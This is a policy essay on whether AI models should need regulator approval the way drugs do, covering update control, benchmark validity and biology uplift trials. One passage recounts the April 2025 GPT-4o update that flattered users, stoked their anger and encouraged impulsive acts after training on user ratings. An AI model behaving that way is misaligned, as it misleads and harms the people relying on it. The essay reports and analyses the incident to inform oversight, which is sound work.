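American law is especially hostile to "prior restraint", in which the government forbids publication in advance instead of punishing unlawful speech afterwards. Castro sees AI models as more like publishing than pharmaceuticals. Thierer and Chilson reason that if "code is speech", then "algorithms are speech". On this view, requiring developers to get permission before releasing a model might violate the First Amendment.

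Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect courts to treat the parts of a model differently. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule requiring a licence to export an encryption program. A district court accepted that the program was speech. The appeals court did not extend that protection to object code, the version that only machines read, and its decision never became binding precedent. By analogy with this case, Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss with one another, but probably not weights, which instruct a computer and mean nothing to a reader. Text that people produce with a model would probably count as their own speech.

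Even if the First Amendment applies, Mark and Scher think approval would probably survive as an "administrative" restraint, a licensing procedure with safeguards for the applicant. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required such safeguards, including quick decisions, prompt review by a judge, and a burden of proof on the censor. If courts treated models like films, an AI regulator could not refuse a release just because the developer's evidence had gaps, as Kelsey did with thalidomide. Courts are more lenient about permits that have nothing to do with content, so much might depend on whether judges thought a test for dangerous abilities concerned the content of a model's output or what the model can do.

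### What the critics would do instead

Thierer and Chilson want regulators to examine each use of AI and add rules only where markets and existing law leave serious risks. For instance, the Department of Transportation would handle vehicles and the FDA would handle medical uses. Lyons relies more on lawsuits, which make companies pay for harm and gradually reveal which design choices cause it. Castro wants a better-funded CAISI to test frontier models with the developers' cooperation. Londoño wants Congress to write clear rules that apply only to significant risks.

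For everyday harms, relying on courts and specialised agencies may well work better than a single check before release, because they can look at what a model did in a particular product. But existing law has to cover AI for this to work. Just Security describes an industry strategy of telling legislators that general laws are adequate, then arguing in court that those laws were not designed for AI. Lawsuits also begin only after someone has been hurt. Society may be able to tolerate that delay if a defect kills a few people before the maker fixes it, but a court could do very little about a defect that killed a million.

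## The case for borrowing only parts of drug regulation

Some researchers would borrow particular tools from drug regulation for AI, such as compulsory reporting, but doubt that the whole system would fit. They leave open whether AI models should ever need a regulator's permission. Carpenter and Ezell give the fullest version of this view. Carpenter, a political scientist, wrote a history of the FDA and co-wrote the model in which approval makes buyers more confident, so he is unlikely to be hostile to the agency. His paper with Ezell takes no position on whether approval is efficient, even for drugs.

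### What made approval work for drugs

Carpenter and Ezell list six conditions that helped approval regulation work in medicine. AI meets some of them in part.

| Condition | Drugs | General-purpose AI models |
|---|---|---|
| An identifiable product | A molecule, in a category that the law defines | Fine-tuning or a new scaffold can change the risks, and nobody has settled when the result is a new product |
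| Identifiable firms | Trials and patents make it clear who is responsible | The large developers are well known, but many of the firms that modify or deploy their models are not |
| Tests that measure risk | Researchers know most of the likely harms and can estimate their frequency | Testers cannot list every serious harm, or put a probability on many of those they can list |
| Observable testing | Human trials need the FDA's permission, so it knows about them | Developers do much of their testing in private |
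| Observable development | Secretly selling a new medicine is hard, partly because insurers won't pay for it | Large training runs need data centres that outsiders can notice, but small modifications leave little trace |
| A supportive industry and professions | The number of firms is manageable, and doctors control prescriptions | There are few frontier developers, but no profession controls who uses a model |

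Regulation helped create several of these conditions for drugs. Trials became easier to observe because companies had to register the drugs they were studying. Regulated companies also set up compliance departments, which keep records and answer officials' questions. Some of the gaps in the AI column may therefore exist because nobody has regulated the industry yet, and Congress could narrow them, for example by requiring large developers to register.

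For this reason, Carpenter and Ezell warn against treating their comparison as an "impossibility result", a proof that something cannot be done. Conditions that were missing in 2024 could appear later, through new policies or changes in the industry.

Carpenter and Ezell see two obstacles as the most serious. One is enforcement, since a regulator would have to make sure that developers test rigorously and that nobody develops or releases models outside the rules. Even the FDA struggles with this. They cite a study of the drugs it approved in 2008, whose makers had committed to 85 follow-up studies and had fulfilled 26 of those commitments five years later. Close supervision can also require a large staff. In banking, American government agencies had more than 60,000 examiners in 2022. Developers can also move to countries with weaker rules.

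Enforcement looks easier for the largest models, whose training is hard to hide, than for cheap modifications of existing models or for foreign laboratories with their own data centres.

The other obstacle, which Carpenter and Ezell consider perhaps the more important, is that drug regulators work with well-defined risks and large samples. Doctors can recognise and measure liver damage, for example, and they know what it does to patients. If a drug damages the liver of one patient in a hundred, a trial of 1,000 people should produce about ten cases. AI regulators would have no past catastrophes to count and no established warning signs to look for.

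The economist Frank Knight used "uncertainty" for situations in which people can list the possible events but cannot give them probabilities. With AI, even the list may be incomplete. Red teaming helps, but it is more likely to find dangers that somebody has already imagined. Financial stress tests had the same weakness before the 2008 crisis, when they did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

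Carpenter and Ezell are right to rank this problem so high, because Congress can't create a reliable test by passing a law, as it can require a company to register. But they don't conclude that regulators should always assume the worst. In their view, the strictest possible rule isn't justified just because someone can imagine the end of the world.

### Checking the model or the products built on it

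The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) grew out of a workshop with former officials, doctors, lawyers, computer scientists and journalists. Many participants answered "No, at least not in that exact form" when asked whether AI needs an FDA. The group did not try to reach a consensus.

The AI Now Institute thinks FDA-style checks work best on finished applications. If a company sells software that sorts emergency patients by urgency, testers know what it is supposed to do and can look for patients it sorts incorrectly. The model underneath has no such stated use, so testers can't list in advance all the harms it might cause. For these models, the institute suggests learning from financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system. At a minimum, it wants developers to document their models and training data so that people testing an application know what it contains.

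The AI Now Institute also wants proof of benefit. AI policy has concentrated on harm, but a regulator can't judge whether benefits outweigh harms without evidence of both. The institute expects this demand to threaten some AI products, because researchers lack good ways to confirm the products' claimed benefits. *Certified Safe* proposes requiring only proof of safety. The two positions can be reconciled by applying them to different products. A hospital can measure whether a triage tool helps its patients, but nobody could agree on one set of benefits to measure for a general-purpose model.

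The institute's most original argument is that drug regulation produces knowledge as well as safety. Before the FDA existed, much of the drug industry was opaque. Once companies needed evidence to enter the market, they had a reason to pay for research into how their drugs worked. The FDA adds its own analysis, and since 2007 the law has required it to share the analysis behind its approvals of new drugs, which doctors and outside researchers can then use. An AI regulator that required similar records would also make it easier to investigate harm later.

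This argument is a problem for anyone who wants the information without the veto. Drug companies produce so much evidence because they can't sell without it, whereas large technology companies treat fines as a budget item, the AI Now Institute observes. The institute considers approval before sale potentially the most powerful stage of regulation, and notes that the FDA's influence drops once a drug is on the market. A law that required the same evidence but gave the regulator no veto might get much less of it, and would need some other serious penalty to make companies comply.

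The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop, supports a veto at the level where the AI Now Institute thinks FDA methods fit worst. The paper draws on interviews with 20 experts and compares AI models mainly with the riskiest class of medical devices. Stein and Dunlop acknowledge that many of those experts may already have favoured an FDA-style system.

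Stein and Dunlop distinguish between where a risk begins and where it spreads. In 2023, for instance, people reportedly used GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to write code for stealing personal information. The model's ability to do this might have come from its training or from a later decision to let it answer such requests. Either way, releasing the model could give that ability to many people at once. Stein and Dunlop therefore want an approval check just before wide release, when a regulator can still stop the risk from spreading.

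A high-risk use would need a second approval from the agency that already oversees the field. The FDA has a similar rule for off-the-shelf software, which needs additional approval in severe-risk settings unless it is already approved for that use. If an electricity company wanted to use an approved AI model in a critical system, the energy regulator would still have to agree, but it could build on the first approval.

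Whether the AI Now Institute or Stein and Dunlop chose the better place for a check depends largely on the harm. Checking applications could catch a triage tool that overlooks strokes. It would do little to stop someone from using a general-purpose model to help with a weapon, because nobody would submit that use for approval. A check on the model could at least test for a few such dangers, even if searching for every possible harm is hopeless.

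Carpenter and Ezell don't choose between the two levels. They see a reason to regulate the companies that deploy models, because these companies may add their own safeguards. But they are poorly placed to run thorough tests, partly because the developer may not give them the access they need.

Checking applications is also proving difficult in medicine, where the FDA has decades of experience. More than 500 comments on the agency's discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI offered widely varying advice, according to *GenAI*, from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS). RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* describes a proposal by Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, for a separate framework for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. Gottlieb thinks such models should be regulated, but not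 as commercial medical devices. His proposal applies the middle view to one area of medicine.

### Learning before the veto

Carpenter and Ezell suggest that lighter rules could prepare the way for stricter ones. A government might start by requiring developers to register their models, report their test results and disclose incidents. Officials would learn who was building what, and where the rules' definitions failed. They could also compare the test results with what later went wrong, and make the tests that had helped predict problems compulsory. Eventually the regulator might know enough to set a standard that a model must meet before release.

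The 1906 law let the federal government inspect medicines on the market and remove them, decades before it gained a veto over new ones. Pharmacologists and statisticians improved their methods over the same decades, and the FDA's standards changed with them. Lighter rules elsewhere did not weaken the American ones. European regulators long demanded less evidence than the FDA, then moved towards its approach, and many observers now consider them stricter.

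A regulator doesn't always have to spend decades on lighter rules before requiring approval. Carpenter and Ezell mention that a 1902 law had already created something like an approval system for vaccines.

Stein and Dunlop propose that the regulator learn by running the approval process. At first, developers would mainly have to be open about their models and submit whatever exploratory evidence they had. The regulator would set fixed thresholds later, once agreed standards existed. In the meantime, developers might give a model only to vetted researchers, much as early drug trials involve few people.

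A veto would force developers to cooperate from the start. Javorsky points out that AI companies have already broken voluntary commitments, and officials can't learn much if companies don't submit reports. But a regulator with a veto and no clear standard could refuse models arbitrarily, or approve all of them while the public assumed they were safe. The revised FRONTIER Act would run a similar risk because it has no binding federal safety standards.

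Carpenter and Ezell raise the most serious objection to their own proposal, which is that the worst harms could arrive before regulators have learned enough to prevent them. Congress responded to Elixir Sulfanilamide with a better law, but recovering from a large enough AI disaster might be much harder. Carpenter and Ezell concede that catastrophic risks may call for stricter rules from the start, but they don't say how a regulator should apply those rules without reliable tests. Because the FDA has a history of reacting to disasters, Stein and Dunlop conclude that AI regulators should act sooner.

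One way to learn without a disaster is to study near misses. Stein and Dunlop recommend that developers report them, and point to aviation, where a similar approach helped reduce the risk of death by 83% between 1998 and 2008. This works if large failures tend to follow smaller ones of the same kind, but nobody knows whether AI catastrophes would.

The short life of AI models is another problem. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a typical drug with the 10 to 15 months in which AI models often come and go. The essay uses this comparison to argue against approval, but it is an equally strong objection to gradual learning by regulators. A regulator that studied one model for two years might end up with good rules for a product that hardly anyone still used.

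### The disputes that decide between the three views

Someone could accept the same history of the FDA as everyone else and still end up with any of the three views, depending on the answers to these questions about AI:

- When does a changed model become a new product? If every update needs approval, the critics are probably right about delay. If updates never need it, the approved model may soon differ from the one people use.
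- Can tests measure the most serious dangers well enough for a regulator to set a standard? Supporters of a veto need this to be true soon, while the middle view can wait longer.
- How often do tests before release miss an ability that a model has?
- Would checking a model prevent deliberate misuse or harmful actions by agents, or does that depend mainly on how companies control access and monitor use?
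- What can a regulator do after people have copied a model's weights? The less it can do, the stronger the case for acting before release.
- Who is responsible when a stranger modifies an open-weight model and someone gets hurt?
- Patients agree to take a drug, but AI can harm people who never used it. Who should accept that risk for them?
- Can regulators treat a possible catastrophe like a rare side effect? If they have to see harm before they can measure it, learning from experience is a poor plan for the worst cases.
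- Should developers have to prove that a model is safe, or should the government have to prove that it is dangerous? And how much could monitoring after release achieve without a veto? The case for borrowing only parts of drug regulation is strongest if monitoring works well on its own.

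## What counts as the approved product when a model keeps changing

The FDA's approval of Journavx covers the tablet's ingredients and dose, the manufacturing steps and the tests that each batch must pass. As long as these stay the same, patients get what the trial volunteers took, and the trial results still apply. With an AI model, users have much less assurance that the product sold under a given name is the one that was tested.

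### How drug and device makers change an approved product

Drug companies have to change their manufacturing over time, because suppliers close and machines wear out. eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* (21 CFR 314.70) requires a company to tell the FDA about every change beyond the variations already allowed in its New Drug Application (NDA). How long the company has to wait depends on the change's potential to harm the drug's identity, strength, quality, purity or potency.

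If that potential is substantial, the company needs approval before it ships the changed product. This usually applies to a new formula, even if only an inactive ingredient changes, and to a new way of making the molecule that might leave different impurities. It also applies to most label changes, which is why Vertex had to wait for a letter before mentioning postoperative pain. For a moderate change, the company notifies the FDA and can start shipping after 30 days unless the agency objects. Minor changes, such as removing an ingredient that only colours the pill, go into an annual report.

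Some changes can take effect as soon as the FDA receives notice of them. Most of these make the drug safer or its quality more certain, such as a stronger warning on the label or an added quality check.

The system works because chemists can compare the old product with the new one. If tablets from a new production line contain the same molecule at the same purity and dissolve in the same way, the manufacturer doesn't have to repeat the clinical trials. AI developers can show that two models are equivalent without retesting only if the weights are identical. If the weights differ, the only dependable way to find out whether the earlier test results still hold is to run the tests again.

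A drug company can also agree on some manufacturing changes with the FDA in advance. It submits a protocol that names the type of change, the tests it will run and the results those tests must produce. If the FDA approves the protocol, the company may later be able to make the change with less notice.

Congress gave medical device makers a broader version of this in December 2022. Under the U.S. Code, a maker can include a "predetermined change control plan" in its application and then make the planned changes without applying again. Such plans appeared as early as 2020, before Congress authorised them, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

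For devices that use AI, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) calls for a description of each planned change, a method for developing and testing it, and an assessment of its benefits and risks. The maker has to set the standards each change must meet beforehand. A company whose software looks for skin cancer in photographs might plan to retrain it on pictures from newer cameras, and promise to release the new version only if it misses no more cancers than the old one.

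The FDA wants plans to contain a limited number of specific changes that the maker can verify. Selling a device that departs from its plan is generally illegal, and a maker will usually have to apply again to change the plan itself.

### What can change behind a model's name

A chatbot has several parts that its provider can alter without renaming it:

- the weights
- the system instructions, which are text the provider places before every conversation
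- the safeguards
- the tools the model can use
- the memory, which holds details from a user's earlier conversations
- the router, which is software that decides which model answers a question

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list several changes to its products. In October 2025 OpenAI changed which model its router chose when a user showed signs of distress. On 22 January 2026 it rewrote the system instructions of GPT-5.2 Instant to make it more conversational. In May 2026 it removed canvas, a writing and coding workspace, from two GPT-5.5 models.

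OpenAI also adjusts how long its models reason before they answer. On 10 January 2026 it shortened two of the settings for GPT-5.2 Thinking. By mistake it also shortened the "Extended" setting, meant for harder problems, and took 25 days to restore it. The notes list five changes to the GPT-5.2 models between 10 January and 10 February, all under the same name.

Developers also replace whole models quickly. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed it from ChatGPT the following February, although other companies could still build on it. GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for 21 months. By late October 2026, OpenAI had reached GPT-6.1, according to its *ChatGPT Release Notes*.

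Many of Anthropic's model names include a date. The time from that date to the retirement date in Anthropic's *Model deprecations* is about 12 months for Claude Opus 4.1 and 25 months for Claude Haiku 3, and closer to 12 for most other recent models. Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. An FDA review of six to ten months would take at least as long as GPT-5 was available in ChatGPT.

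When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 in March 2026, existing conversations automatically continued on a newer model. Companies that build products on someone else's model can also have that model changed by its provider. In its 2026 discussion paper, the FDA suggested evaluating the finished medical device and leaving the underlying model to the device's maker. According to Covington, the agency asked how the maker could detect and respond to the provider's updates, perhaps through contracts or technical controls.

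Frequent changes also make it harder to learn from harm. Carpenter and Ezell note that the FDA can pool the experiences of thousands of patients because they took the same molecule. If several users reported that GPT-5.2 had given them dangerous advice in early 2026, an investigator would first have to work out which version each had used. A new name can also be misleading, since a new model may be almost the same as an old one. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that a regulator might not count such a model as a new product.

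### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT over two days, 24 and 25 April 2025. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, told them their doubts were justified, stoked their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. AI researchers call this tendency to please the user "sycophancy".

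OpenAI described the causes a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company trains its updates partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several scoring systems rate them, and a procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI had added a score based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and made changes involving memory and fresher data.

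Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main scoring system, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new score probably increased sycophancy further.

OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its automated tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users seeking dangerous help. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk and were researching related problems. Some of the expert testers who talk to each new version said that this one "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose the good test results over their unease and released the update.

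OpenAI saw there was a problem by Sunday 27 April and changed the system instructions that night to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got it back before paying users, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let bad behaviour block a launch even when the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also promised to announce subtle updates. It hadn't announced this one in advance because it expected the effects to be fairly minor.

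A regulator relying on OpenAI's tests would probably have approved the update. A reviewer as stubborn as Frances Kelsey might have asked what the testers meant by "off", but only if OpenAI had submitted the update for review. Under a rule that covered only major changes, OpenAI might not have had to submit it, since the company had considered the update a small one.

If OpenAI had needed permission for every change, it would also have needed permission to undo this one, which could have delayed the reversal. Drug law lets companies strengthen a warning before the FDA has reviewed the new wording. An AI regulator could likewise let developers return to an approved version immediately. In June 2025 OpenAI also withdrew an update to its o4-mini model less than a week after release, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. The update was meant only to improve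 the length of the model's answers.

### Six months of changes under three rules

A regulator approves Larch, a hypothetical hosted model whose training took 2 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, at the end of December. Its developer wants to make eight changes over the next six months, and the regulator could handle them under one of three rules.

Under the strictest rule, every change needs approval. Under a threshold rule, the developer needs approval only if further training uses more than 10% of the original computation, or if Larch scores above a set level on tests for dangerous abilities. Under an agreed plan, the developer can adjust Larch's tone and style and send questions to other approved models, provided each update passes a fixed set of safety tests. The developer can also return to an approved version, or to one that passed those tests, at any time.

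| Month | Change to Larch | Every change needs approval | Threshold | Agreed plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Friendlier system instructions | Waits | Goes ahead | Goes ahead after tests |
| February | Fine-tuning on users' ratings, with 0.1% of the original computation | Waits | Goes ahead | Goes ahead after tests |
| February | Return to January's weights after complaints about flattery | Waits | Goes ahead | Goes ahead at once |
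| March | Ten times more reasoning time for hard questions | Waits | Waits if ability scores cross the line | Waits |
| April | Router sends easy questions to a smaller approved model | Waits | Goes ahead | Goes ahead after tests |
| April | A tool for running computer code | Waits | Waits if ability scores cross the line | Waits |
| May | Looser filter on biology questions | Waits | Goes ahead | Waits |
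| June | More training on computer code, with 15% of the original computation | Waits | Waits | Waits |

If each review takes 30 days and the regulator does one at a time, approving all eight changes takes 240 days. Users would also have to put up with the flattering version for another 30 days while the regulator considered its removal. Reviewing the changes in parallel would be quicker, but the regulator would then be testing each one on a version of Larch that other changes were about to replace. In the GPT-4o update, changes that had looked fine separately caused problems in combination.

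Even reviewing every change would not catch every problem, because a product can get worse when nobody has changed it. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) raises this difficulty for medical devices that use generative AI. A device's performance can drift if, for instance, a hospital starts treating a different mix of patients.

The threshold is much easier to run, but the regulator would never see the looser biology filter, because it doesn't make Larch any more capable. It does give more people access to what Larch could already do, which may make it the most dangerous change on the list. The developer could also divide June's training into two runs of 7.5% each, unless the regulator added them together. Somebody would have to repeat the tests after each change to find out whether the extra reasoning time or the new tool had pushed Larch over the ability threshold, and by then the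 developer would have done much of the work that an application requires.

The agreed plan seems the best of the three for a developer's own updates. The regulator can concentrate on the filter, the added abilities and the large training run, while the developer can correct a mistake the same day. But February's fine-tuning would still reach the public, as happened at OpenAI, if nobody thought to include a test for flattery.

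A plan could also permit a gradual decline. Suppose Larch refuses 99% of dangerous requests when the regulator approves it, and the plan lets each update lower that rate by up to one percentage point from the previous version. After ten updates, Larch could be refusing only 89% and answering 11%, up from 1% at approval. The regulator can prevent this by comparing every update with the version it approved.

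Device law contains a similar precaution. A company can often get a new device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Under the U.S. Code, the comparison must be with the version of the older device that the FDA reviewed, not a version its maker has since changed under a plan.

It is also unclear how well these plans would work for a general-purpose model. A skin-cancer detector has one job, and its maker can check the answers against biopsies. Retraining Larch to write better code might alter how it answers questions about medicine or poisons. According to Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026), the FDA raises a version of this problem in its discussion paper, asking what should happen if a maker can't fully specify future changes in advance. The agency could accept more uncertainty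 before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz says that the FDA's device centre has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it.

### How laws and bills define a substantial change

Legislators have mostly dealt with updates by using the word "substantial". The July version of Trahan's FRONTIER Act defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original training and any later "substantial modification". Developers of frontier models would have had to publish a report on a model's capabilities and risks when releasing a new or substantially modified version. According to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office, a new Commerce Department official would have had 180 days to write the criteria for "substantial".

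Adding up the computation stops developers from avoiding the law by training in stages. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and then substantially modified with another 2 × 10²⁵ would exceed the threshold. But changing Larch's filter or system instructions involves no training, so the official would need other criteria to decide whether such changes were substantial.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, also requires a report for a "substantially modified" frontier model and counts later fine-tuning towards the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It doesn't define "substantially modified".

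The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, defines a substantial change more fully for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. This is close to the FDA's approach to devices, but it is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which has no single intended purpose.

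A vague definition does limited damage when the only consequence is a published report. It would matter far more under a law like Schiff's MONITOR Act, where it could determine which updates had to wait for approval. The July FRONTIER bill partly avoided the problem for the largest developers, because their outside assessors would have worked continuously and could have asked for records at any time, whether or not the latest update counted as substantial.

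### Finding out which changes alter the risk

Researchers could measure how often updates make a model more dangerous. For a year, developers could run the same tests of dangerous abilities and safeguards before and after every change, then report the results to a regulator by type of change. They would also need to test combinations of changes.

If 60 edits to system instructions produced no measurable increase in risk, the regulator could be about 95% confident that fewer than one such edit in 20 would produce one, assuming future edits resemble those studied. With 300 edits, the limit would be one in 100. The regulator might then treat these edits like a change in a pill's colour and ask for an annual list of them. If one fine-tuning run in ten weakened a model's refusals, there would be a good case for making developers wait for approval.

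At its early 2026 pace, OpenAI would make about 60 changes a year across all kinds, so several developers would have to pool their results to learn much about each kind. The findings would also depend on the tests. Such a study using the tests OpenAI had in April 2025 would have recorded the GPT-4o update as harmless.

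## What an approval test would measure, and how mature the testing is

OpenAI's launch tests missed the flattery in GPT-4o because none of them measured it. Drug companies overlook harms too, but before they run a large trial they have to state what the drug is for, who should take it and what would count as success. An AI regulator would need answers to similar questions before it could tell a pass from a failure.

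### What gives a trial result its meaning

The pain scores from the Journavx trials are useful because Vertex chose an indication (acute pain), a population (adults recovering from surgery), a comparison and an endpoint before it saw any results. The trials needed a comparison because pain fades after an operation whatever the patient takes, and patients on the placebo improved too.

Fixing the endpoint in advance protects against lucky findings. Suppose the maker of a useless drug measures 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of looking like a success by accident. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A company that could choose its endpoint after seeing the results would base its application on an accidental success.

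None of these choices is obvious for a general-purpose model. The AI Now Institute observes that developers of such models seldom make specific, testable claims about them, so there is no indication to start from. A regulator could write the claims itself. For a catastrophic risk, the claim would concern harm, for example that a model does not help people with little training produce a virus. Such a claim can be tested, but each danger needs its own claim and test.

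A model's score depends on who is asking. Suppose a model gives safe answers to 95% of health questions from adults and 60% of those from teenagers in distress. If these teenagers ask a tenth of the test questions, the model scores 91.5%. If they ask half, it scores 77.5%. Each score is correct for its mix of users, so the regulator has to decide which mix resembles the public. For deliberate misuse, the relevant population is people who want to do harm, who won't volunteer for a trial.

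The July version of the FRONTIER Act excluded risks that come from information people could find without AI. That suggests comparing people who have the model with people who have only the internet. This comparison is getting harder to arrange as search engines add AI answers. A regulator could instead compare each new model with the best one already on sale, but that could miss a large increase in risk that builds up over several models. If ten successive models each raise an attacker's chance of success 20% above the previous model's, each looks like a modest change, but together they raise it about sixfold.

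Nobody can run a trial whose endpoint is an epidemic, so testers have to measure a milder or earlier outcome and infer the rest from it.

### Off-label prescribing as a counterexample

Doctors may lawfully prescribe an approved drug for purposes the FDA has never reviewed, and they often do. *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, 2006) estimated that 21% of the use of 160 common drugs in the United States in 2001 was off-label. Nearly three-quarters of that off-label use had little or no scientific support.

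The FDA judges a drug for one use and tolerates many others, which weakens the objection that nobody can approve a product with open-ended uses. An AI regulator could likewise test a model for a few dangers and leave the rest to its users.

Drugs have two advantages here, though. Some of the evidence carries over to new uses, because a pill that damages the liver can do so whatever condition it is prescribed for. And a trained professional who knows the patient decides whether to try an untested use. Even so, untested uses do more harm. *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events in an Adult Population* (Eguale et al., 2016) reports on about 46,000 patients in Quebec. Off-label prescriptions, meaning those for unapproved uses, led to side effects at a rate 54% higher than approved uses did when they lacked strong evidence. Those with strong evidence were about as safe as approved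 uses.

Almost every use of a chatbot is off-label in this sense, and usually no professional is involved. A narrow approval could still be worth having, provided the public understood how little of the model's use it covered.

### Benchmarks as surrogate endpoints

Most AI testing relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark score is a surrogate endpoint. For example, a model's score on multiple-choice questions about viruses matters only as a sign of what somebody could do with the model's help.

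Medicine has learned to be careful with surrogates. Patients who have many extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, against placebo. It enrolled only patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed, so by the surrogate the treatment had worked in all of them. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt et al., 1991) reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

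The extra beats did predict death, but suppressing them with these drugs didn't prevent it. For a surrogate to be valid, a treatment's effect on it must predict the treatment's effect on the final outcome. To test this, researchers collect many trials that measured both and check whether the treatments that improved the surrogate most also improved the outcome most. The evidence is strong for blood pressure, since several different kinds of drug that lower it also prevent strokes, but weak for many cancer surrogates. *The Strength of Association Between Surrogate End Points and Survival in Oncology* (Prasad et al., 2015) reviewed studies of this kind and found that about half the correlations with survival were weak.

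The equivalent for AI would be evidence that when a model's score rises, people can do correspondingly more with it. Researchers have hardly begun to collect this evidence. They have mostly studied whether benchmarks agree with one another, which is an easier question. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses mathematics as an example. If several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and this pattern should distinguish mathematics from other abilities (discriminant validity).

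In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. They grouped the benchmarks by what each was supposed to measure and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. Safety benchmarks in the same group often ranked the models quite differently. Ability benchmarks had the opposite problem, because a test of knowledge and a test of reasoning often agreed as closely as two tests of reasoning.

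The BBQ-accuracy benchmark is supposed to detect social bias, but it seems to measure something else. Its rankings matched those of reasoning benchmarks better than those of other bias benchmarks. According to Desai and colleagues, it is often the only bias benchmark companies report when they release a commercial model.

Two safety benchmarks may disagree because "bias" covers several different things, so their disagreement doesn't prove that either is bad. The study left out tests with more than one exchange or with human judges, so it doesn't cover the more elaborate tests for dangerous abilities. But if a regulator required models to pass a bias benchmark, whether it approved some models would depend on which benchmark it chose.

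*Measuring what Matters* (2025), which reviewed 445 articles from leading conferences, describes the science of evaluating language models as in its early stages. It offers a checklist for benchmark designers, based on the concern that a high score can mislead if the test is only weakly linked to the ability it is meant to measure.

### What access to a model does for people

A few researchers have measured people directly instead of relying on a surrogate. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a study that closely resembled a Phase III trial. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters off. Over eight weeks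 in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five laboratory tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The people who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

The main endpoint, which the team had registered beforehand, was completing all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) did so, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, though the difference could be due to chance. The AI group also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

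Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) had reported a much larger effect on a related task. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recovering a virus. The studies differed in their participants and models, so the comparison is rough. Still, a regulator that tested only written plans might conclude that the models were very dangerous, even if watching people at the bench would suggest that they barely mattered.

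The trial doesn't settle even the question it was designed to answer. So few people finished that its results are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as they had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% by the usual statistical standard. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated an improvement of about 1.4 times, again with a wide range.

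The result was also soon out of date. Hong and colleagues published it about six months after the trial ended, and it is no reassurance about the much stronger models of late 2026.

Even trials on the same subject are hard to compare. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) also studied "novices", but its tasks were done on a computer, and 47 of its 57 participants had science or engineering backgrounds and could program in Python. Drug trials avoid some of this confusion by publishing detailed rules about who may enrol.

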